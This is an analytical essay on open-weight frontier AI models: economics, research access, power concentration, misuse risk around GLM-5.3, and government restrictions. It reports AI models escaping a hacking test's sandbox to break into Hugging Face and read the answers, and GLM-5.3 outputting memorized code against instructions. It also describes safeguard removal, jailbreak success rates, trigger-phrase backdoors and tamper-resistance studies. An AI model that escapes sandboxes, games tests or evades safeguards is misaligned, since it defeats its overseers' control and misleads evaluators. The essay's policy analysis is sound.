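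The second objection omits timing. Customers may pay for a frontier model for three months and then switch to a free equivalent before the developer has recovered its costs. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect, because many companies and volunteers shared the work on Linux, while a single company usually pays to develop a frontier model before earning anything from it.

So far, investment has not fallen. Nvidia's shares lost 17% as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1, partly because they expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Investment can therefore grow quickly alongside strong open models, though it might have grown even faster without those models. Any effect on investment could also increase if open models get closer to the frontier than R1 did.

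Nathan Lambert agrees with Ball about the slowdown but welcomes it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argues that lower profits will leave closed developers with less to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money. He thinks society will benefit from more time to deal with new abilities while cheap models spread existing ones through the economy. Neil Chilson, another critic of Ball, says that putting AI to use faster is itself a form of acceleration.

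Others claim the opposite, that openness speeds up development by spreading methods and sharpening competition. Lambert gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a design researchers introduced in late 2024 that lets a model process long texts with less computation. By mid-2026 Moonshot had built a related design into K3, and Ai2 and Alibaba had used similar ones. Moonshot says K3's changes to architecture, training and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. However, this example mainly shows the value of published research, because a company can describe a method in a paper and still keep its model's weights secret.

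There is less evidence about rivalry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Moonshot launched K3, and some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models ready for such moments. Taboga found no public evidence of this. Eight days is enough time to bring forward a release but not to train a new model, so competition may get models to the public earlier without speeding up the underlying research.

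Nobody has measured whether openness speeds up AI development overall. It could slow progress by reducing the money available for the largest training runs, or speed it up by letting more people work on efficiency. Lambert also notes that catching up costs less than inventing something new. If the leading companies invested less, open developers would have fewer advances to copy and might slow down too.

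Ball's objection applies most strongly to open models at the frontier. If open models trail closed ones by six months or more, the closed models' developers have longer to recover their costs, and customers still get cheap models later.

### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through its developer's service can study only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, the researcher can also see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes text, and change them to find out what they do.

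One method produces a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, and compares the activations:

steering vector = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

Adding the vector to the model's activations while it runs usually strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting the vector usually weakens it. If subtracting a vector for toxic language makes the model's answers less toxic, this is evidence that the vector captures something the model uses, and developers may also be able to use the vector to control the behaviour.

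Upadhyay and colleagues describe several findings of this kind. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that models from the same family, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, arrange their internal representations of words in very similar ways. They used this similarity to transfer steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where the vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own. In 2022 Meng and colleagues found where GPT models store particular facts and changed those facts by editing the weights. Others compared a model's activations before and after chat training to identify the concepts it had learned during that training. Upadhyay and colleagues also count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of LLaMA to develop tests, defences or ways to interpret models.

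Developers can do such research on their own models, but outsiders may ask different questions and have less reason to hide bad results. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies now decide who can work at the frontier and what research those people may do. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) adds that closed developers design and grade their own safety tests. Its author works for Reflection, a company that makes open models.

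But all of these findings could have come from small models, so outsiders may not need the weights of the largest ones. As a compromise, Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of K3. The company would train it on the same data, then distil the larger model into it. It would come with a permissive licence, the training scripts or equivalent documentation, and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year and compulsory after that.

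They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. Training accounts for $70,000 of this, based on 5,700 hours of GPU time. That seems far too low for a model that must learn from the same data as a frontier model. Researchers commonly estimate the computation for training like this:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If each GPU performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 5,700 GPU-hours is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Training the analog on that much data would cost around $6 million, a small part of the budget for a frontier model. By one estimate, the computing for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost $170 million. The analog is therefore affordable, but less easily than the proposal suggests.

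The main doubt is whether findings from an analog would apply to the full model. In the experiments behind the proposal, the models that received steering vectors had at most 8 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may behave in ways that small ones do not. For example, researchers can learn little about how a stronger model would plan a long cyberattack from a small model that cannot carry one out.

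Supervised access would let researchers study the full model on its developer's computers. Anthropic already allows some outside organisations to evaluate models before release, as it did with Opus 5.5. Evaluators could learn more if they could also inspect and alter activations, and the weights would not have to leave the company. But the developer would still choose the researchers and approve their experiments, which Konwinski objects to. A government or an independent body could make those decisions instead.

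Open models some months behind the frontier are enough for most research, and few universities could run a model as large as K3 anyway. The best research argument for open frontier models is that some behaviour appears only in the newest models. Supervised access could meet much of the need to study that behaviour, if developers did not control the access alone.

### Preventing a few organisations from controlling AI

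Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*Media Monitor*, 2026). If a few companies own all the best models, they can decide who uses them, for what and at what price. A government could gain similar control by pressuring those companies. Menlo Ventures estimated that three suppliers handle about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The industry letter of July 2026, published by Microsoft (2026), asks policymakers to keep "the frontier plural".

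Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a more personal version of this argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay for the Journal of Democracy. An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company, and a government may later demand it. With an open model, the activist can keep the plan on their own computer. Open models also help people without a bank card that American companies accept. The foundation has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants, and Gladstein has seen them build apps for prisoners' families and tools for communicating during internet shutdowns.

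Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. A larger model needs better hardware or a hosting company, which can also receive demands for data. Governments can download open models too, and a state that already watches its citizens could use the same models to read far more of their messages.

The main objection is that open weights are most useful to those who already have the most computing power. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 chips. A university with that many can run one such system, while a cloud company with 64,000 can run a thousand. The cloud company can also combine K3 with its own private models, data and customers. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that the cost of running a model rises with use, even if its weights are free. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing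 the race* reported that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it did not have enough computing capacity.

Share prices offer some support for this objection. In the days around K3's launch, Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%, while Alibaba's fell less than 1% and Xiaomi's rose. Taboga suggests that Zhipu and MiniMax depended on selling models, while the larger companies could also earn money from cloud services, devices and existing customers. But other events moved markets that week, including fighting between the United States and Iran, so K3 may not explain the difference. If Taboga is right, publishing weights takes power from companies that sell only models and gives some of it to companies that own data centres.

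*Open for Business*, a 2023 study of the politics of "open" AI, also doubts that openness alone will create real competition. According to the study, the most open systems let outsiders build on them and, to some extent, audit them, but outsiders still need chips and data to compete with the companies that own the most of both.

Even so, unequal access can be much better than none. An activist needs only one private copy of a good enough model, even if a cloud company runs thousands. A government that can host an open model has more leverage when negotiating with suppliers of closed models. Both can manage with a model that is behind the frontier.

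The case for releasing frontier models openly is stronger for people who worry that one company or state could use a short lead to gain lasting control. If a better model greatly accelerated its owner's research, releasing an open equivalent six months later might be too late. But this argument works only if the leading developer publishes its best model, which an organisation seeking control would avoid doing. Publishing K3, for example, does not give anyone a model that Anthropic or OpenAI has kept for internal use.

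### Keeping a model when the supplier changes course

Customers can lose access to a closed model without warning, as happened in June 2026 when the American government forced Fable 5 off the market. A hospital or ministry that keeps an open model's weights on its own machines does not face this risk. It can also keep sensitive data in the country, test one fixed version thoroughly and use that version for years.

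The World Economic Forum article compares dependence on a few closed suppliers with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from one security company disabled computers around the world. Open models protect users from a supplier's sudden changes, but they do not guarantee variety. Most new derivatives are based on Qwen, so a serious flaw in its weights could affect thousands of products, though their owners could at least choose when to replace the model.

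Anyone who wants a better version still depends on someone to publish it, and most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies. On a Lawfare podcast in 2025, Ben Brooks raised the possibility that China could use open weights to spread its technology and make other countries dependent on it. Lambert thinks Chinese companies originally published weights to win users and attention, especially abroad. If so, they might publish less once they no longer need the attention. President Xi's recent support for open-source AI makes this less likely in the near future.

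A Chinese model may also carry political bias. Some censorship comes from a filter on the Chinese company's service and disappears when someone else hosts the model. But training can also teach the model itself to avoid certain subjects or repeat an official position. Anyone with the weights can try to correct this with further training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

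Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase and then write insecure code. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. Taboga warns that running a Chinese model on trusted local computers stops prompts from reaching its developer but does not remove risks in the weights, which need independent checks. The paper offers no evidence that any well-known Chinese model contains such a flaw. American models could contain one too, and outsiders cannot search a closed model's weights for it.

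Countries that want to avoid Chinese models can use American ones such as Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open, which are somewhat weaker, but they then depend on American companies for updates. They may also need foreign chips to expand or replace their machines. A country could reduce its dependence on new releases by funding its own model, as Switzerland has done with Apertus, but that model would probably be less capable.

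Independence is therefore a weak reason to release the weights of the most advanced models. A ministry that needs an AI system it can rely on for several years gains more from a tested model and the staff to maintain it than from immediate access to the weights of each new leading model. Being several months behind is a serious disadvantage mainly where an opponent can exploit the gap, such as in defending computer networks.

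## Misuse and copies that cannot be recalled

Critics of open frontier models rarely object to small or outdated ones. They worry that a model may become so dangerous that nobody should hand out copies of it, because the developer cannot reverse that decision. Their argument has five premises:

1. People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
2. Nobody can monitor what they do with it.
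3. The developer cannot withdraw access.
4. The developer cannot repair a flaw in every copy.
5. The model lets people do serious harm that they could not have done otherwise.

Premises 1 to 4 hold for almost any open-weight model, including one that only sorts photographs. They explain why a bad release would be permanent, but a release is bad only if the model adds serious harm.

### Why a release is permanent

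People with a model's weights can often train away its refusals, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its 2026 tests of open models. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers removed the refusals from a copy and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an outsider could achieve. Wallace and colleagues described the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

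A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse. In 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, linked the group to the Chinese state and banned its accounts. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could manage teams of hacking agents on private copies of open models, where no provider would see them. Closed services also miss some misuse, such as the thousands of false accounts behind the distillation disputes, and companies that host open models can choose to screen requests. Monitoring disappears completely only when people run a model themselves, which attackers have the most reason to do.

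The American government could force Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it could not have done the same with GLM-5.3 after Zhipu published the weights on 25 August. According to the Italian firm noze, by 2 September people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times and one set of quantised (compressed) copies another 74,544 times. The model's download page later listed 37 quantised versions. The download counts overstate the number of users, but anyone who still has a copy can make more.

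The security firm Irregular told Zhipu's GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, and the model repeatedly output such code anyway, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Zhipu could correct this flaw in a later version, but existing copies would still have it.

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a summary of articles in MIT Technology Review, reports that some experts compare open models to Linux, whose users find and repair flaws together. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user, since a company whose coding agent ignores instructions will want a better version. But an attacker has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse to help.

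### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the misuse risk of open models. The assessor picks a specific threat, such as automated hacking, and asks how far existing tools already make it possible and how well existing defences stop it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what the open model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison.

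In an experiment, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss for misuse. The copy did worse than o3, a closed model already on sale, and in biology it was at most slightly better than other open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to publish gpt-oss's weights.

How much an open release adds to the risk of misuse depends on when it happens. If OpenAI had published the gpt-oss weights two years earlier, when open models were much weaker, they would have added far more. The risk also depends on defences, since a model that can exploit an old software flaw does little harm once everyone has installed the fix.

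### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with the results below. CyberGym tests how well a model finds flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test how well it turns them into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
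| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (six-hour limit) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

The lead on CyberGym is too small to mean much. In a different test of finding flaws, Irregular found that memorized training code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. Closed models also used memorized code. Public benchmarks built on well-known software may therefore overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in unfamiliar code. Zhipu also adjusted the six-hour limit on ExploitGym for each model's usual speed instead of using clock time, which makes the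 comparison with Kimi K3 hard to interpret.

Outside testing by Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the large improvement, finding GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security tests and strengthen the safeguards. Selected partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Zhipu released the weights after 11 days, three days early.

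Zhipu had built three layers of protection. It screened requests to its service, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, Zhipu acknowledged at the time that only the refusal training would still work after the weights came out. Zhipu also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce that restriction only on its own service.

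On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the announcement and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reported his post and suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated. It noted that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in the joint American and British tests. But K3 was weaker than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, so its failures were poor evidence about the new model.

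### Anthropic's report and the replies

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. The model built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown flaw in a browser and tested the resulting attack on an isolated system.

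Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The testers concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though defenders could benefit too. CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and, on 17 September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

*Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reported that versions of the model without safeguards were already circulating online, so attackers may not have had to remove the safeguards themselves. Irregular did not need such a version, because the official model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios.

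Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. But CAISI and Irregular have no such interest in Claude's sales, and they also found that GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking. Anthropic's choice of comparison matters more than its commercial interest. It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was released in April and was already five months old. Mythos 5 was much better at building attacks, so "nearly as good as Mythos" applies only to the older model.

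Those who welcomed the release argued that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Zhipu wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. By mid-September, 100 security companies were using GLM models in their products or work. DeepLearning.AI's item welcomed competition between laboratories, especially when they publish weights that anyone can study and change.

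Small software projects could benefit a lot from this, because few would get into a programme for selected partners. But Anthropic's restricted programme also helped defenders, as organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Zhipu's partners had 11 days of early access. Even after someone finds a flaw, it stays dangerous until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it.

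An article in Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. This advice makes sense whether or not companies publish frontier weights. But even if attackers will eventually get such models, a delay of several months can prevent harm if defenders use that time to secure their systems.

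### What GLM-5.3 added

On 24 August, the best open-weight model for building attacks was probably Kimi K3, which CAISI had independently scored at 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, released the next day, scored 54.4%. The release gave people who wanted to work without a provider watching a model that scored about 22 points higher.

Stronger closed models already existed, but they were an alternative to GLM-5.3 only for attackers who could misuse them. Access to Mythos 5 was restricted, and attackers using GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to get past its safeguards without losing their accounts. A skilled group might manage that for a while. Less skilled attackers probably gained more from GLM-5.3, if they could pay someone to host it or find a copy small enough to run on their own machines.

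GLM-5.3's marginal risk in August looks larger than that of gpt-oss a year earlier, because GLM-5.3 was clearly ahead of the open models already available and gpt-oss was not. GLM-5.3 would have added little risk if another developer had published an equally capable model the week before.

Small increases can also add up over several releases. An assessor might have called Kimi K3's gain of about 8 points over GLM-5.2 minor, but the best open score more than doubled in the ten weeks between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. An assessment of one release cannot show how much a series has changed. Higher benchmark scores also don't translate directly into harm, because real networks have people and software looking for intruders.

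### Evidence of real attacks

The evidence against GLM-5.3 comes from tests of its capabilities, which do not show whether anyone has used it to attack a real target. In August 2026 the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Dream published this in the week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, before the weights were public, so the model's release cannot have caused the attack. The attackers may not have used open weights at all, because an open-source agent can also run on a closed model.

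A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that open models are not being misused. When attackers use a closed model, its provider can connect their requests to an attack. When attackers run their own copy of a model, investigators usually have only the traces left on the victim's computers, which may not show which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it. Misuse of closed models is easier to document, so a simple count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

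### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best example of an open model helping defenders comes from July 2026. OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they read the test's answers. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its security team wanted AI to help work out what the intruder had done.

The team first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This required sending the models large numbers of the intruder's real commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

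Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to help reconstruct the order of events, identify the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack, which was among the first known real intrusions by autonomous AI.

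The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders during an attack. A company under attack cannot wait for a provider to check its identity, and it may not want to send stolen passwords and internal records to an outside service. Running a copy of a model on its own machines avoids both problems and keeps the provider from changing the rules during the investigation.

But the case does not show that open models have to be at the frontier, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being some months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Hugging Face needed a model that could read and organise evidence, which takes much less offensive skill than building a new attack. A model trained to explain attacks but not to create them might have done just as well, if developers can separate the two abilities.

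A closed provider could also have solved the problem by approving security teams in advance. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5. Such programmes would help large companies more than small ones, which may not think of applying until someone attacks them. Small companies would also struggle to run GLM-5.2, whose 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at eight bits each. Hugging Face had unusually suitable staff and equipment. Because its business is open models, it also has a commercial interest in telling a story in which one succeeds.

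One incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. A comparison would need to cover many intrusions, including ones where attackers used open models, and defenders know much less about those.

### Removing dangerous training data

Developers could make open weights safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. Training away the model's refusals would not then expose that material, because the model never learned it.

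For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models performed about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted learning the missing material when the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. Protections added only after the initial training failed at least ten times sooner.

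The resistance is less impressive when measured in computing time. One data-centre GPU could train a model of this size on 300 million tokens in roughly nine hours, so an attacker would probably have more trouble finding suitable text than paying for the computing.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers included them in a prompt, so an attacker with a search tool or a collection of documents could get around part of the protection. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a larger model might be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

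Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than specialist knowledge of biology, because understanding a software flaw well enough to fix it also helps someone exploit it. Filtering the original data also would not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in skill over GLM-5.2, because the two share a base model and all of the gains came from later training.

Zhipu describes the skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. This is only partly convincing, because the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. A developer could leave out this training, but the model would then be less useful to defenders, and its ability to build attacks might still grow as it got better at programming.

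### Training that resists tampering

Another approach trains a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore dangerous abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues described one version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of such fine-tuning.

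Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the test, even a different order of training examples, could make the protection fail. A developer who tests only a few attacks may therefore think a model is much safer than it is. A more recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every tampering attack, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's articles.

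Partial protection can still help, because fewer people will remove a safeguard if doing so takes expert knowledge and a lot of computing power. But one expert can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download, so tamper resistance has to hold against the most capable person willing to share them.

Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more open as evidence of its safety grows. AISI also recommends combining several measures, but warns that no current approach guarantees safety. Staged release gives a developer time to test a model and lets defenders use it first. But after the last stage, the developer has no more control over the weights than if it had published them on the first day.

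### Leaked models as a hazard

A leak can be more dangerous than a release because the developer may not have prepared the model for the public. Laboratories keep unfinished models and, for testing, versions without safeguards. Mythos 5, for example, had its cybersecurity safeguards deliberately removed. If its weights leaked, attackers would get a model that scored nearly 24 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and had less protection to overcome.

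Leaks also bypass the developer's judgement about which models are safe to share. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it added little risk. A thief would be more likely to want a company's best model. Attackers have no equal substitute for that model, so a leak could add much more risk.

The known leaks of weights provide little evidence about what would happen if someone stole a frontier model in 2026. LLaMA had no training to refuse harmful requests, but it was far too weak to carry out a complex attack on a computer network. Miqu was an older model, and Mistral had already published a strong model.

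Practical obstacles would slow the spread of such a model. It might need unfamiliar software and dozens of expensive chips, and established hosting companies would probably refuse to offer it. These obstacles would also affect defenders, perhaps more than attackers. Hugging Face could openly use GLM-5.2 under its licence. A security team would hesitate to run stolen weights, but a criminal group would not care about the missing licence.

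If the thief kept the weights secret, defenders might not know that attackers had the model. The developer would have had no chance to warn software makers or give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Zhipu did for 11 days with GLM-5.3.

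## What governments restrict and what that does to the balance

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched both off the same day. Four days later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, and no government can switch off a model whose weights are public. Laws can affect open-weight models only indirectly, and some restrictions on closed models make open ones more attractive.

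### Where a law can act

The developer is easiest to restrict before it publishes a model's weights, because it still holds every copy. But governments have much more power over their own companies than over foreign ones. China could forbid Moonshot to publish a model, while the United States can only threaten to withhold something Moonshot wants, such as chips or American customers. After publication, an order to the developer affects only its next model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work even then, but only at the right chokepoints.

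Hosting companies are one such chokepoint. They have offices, contracts and bank accounts, so courts can enforce rules against them, and Stout thinks companies that provide access to models are often the best point of control. A rule for hosts would limit access to large models more than small ones. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so most of its users would notice if American hosts dropped it. A small Qwen model fits on a laptop, and anyone can get a copy from a foreign website or a colleague.

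A government can also regulate the companies that use a model, if it can find out which ones do. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Most models on Hugging Face do not name a parent model, so a company may not know what it is using. Large companies have lawyers and auditors and would mostly obey a rule, but nobody would check whether hobbyists did.

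Chips are easier to track than files because they are physical and expensive, and few companies can make the best ones. But limits on chips affect future training and large-scale hosting, not weights that people already have. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that American controls mainly target the chips used for training, while open models reduce the computing a country needs to use AI in its factories.

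Companies can also rent chips in another country. The Commerce Department issued rules against this on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences.

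### The June order and GLM-5.2

The order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It covered Mythos and Fable and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

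Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

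The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called it an unsettled question whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. No court had to decide, because the Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

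Zhipu took advantage of the gap. It offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and published the weights under the permissive MIT licence on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (GMT8 Press, 2026) quotes Zhipu's announcement, which referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable". Zhipu opened access at 17:21, probably a deliberate choice, since Anthropic had received its order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time.

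The order cannot have caused Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes longer than a day. It may have influenced the release date, and it gave Zhipu a sales argument. GLM-5.2 led the rankings of openly available models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, but the rankings don't measure how many Claude users switched to it. Open models' share of tokens at Vercel rose in June and July, but monthly totals can't separate the effect of an 18-day ban from that of new models and low prices.

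### The July debate

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, officials who wanted to limit Chinese open models tried again. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Another idea that year was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported.

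Zhipu's experience suggests that an Entity List entry would do less than Axios implied. The list mainly restricts what others may send to a company. Zhipu was already on it when it published GLM-5.2, yet Americans could still download the weights and buy access to its models through Vercel. A listing might scare off cautious customers but would not stop downloads. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* said that downloadable weights could make even an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

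### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter in response, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights give small companies and universities access to advanced AI, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a handful of closed models would be single points of failure.

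The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also asked it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Chinese models were the ones at risk of restriction, but the letter never mentions China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

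The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with an updated list, listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX.

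Most of these companies would make money from the policy they recommended. Besides Nvidia, they include the open-model developer Mistral, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and investors whose start-ups need cheap models. DoorDash, a later signatory, was under investigation in Congress for its use of Chinese models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

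OpenAI fits this pattern less well, since it mainly sells closed models. But it gave up little by signing, because the letter didn't require anyone to publish anything and OpenAI had already released gpt-oss. Refusing to sign didn't necessarily mean supporting a ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also opposed one, even though he objected that developers cannot revoke or update powerful models after release.

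The letter makes a better case against a ban than against safety rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues there is no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model, including Chinese ones, onto the American market if it passes tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. A government could enforce this condition on hosts and software vendors, but not on people who download the files at home.

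### What Washington did next

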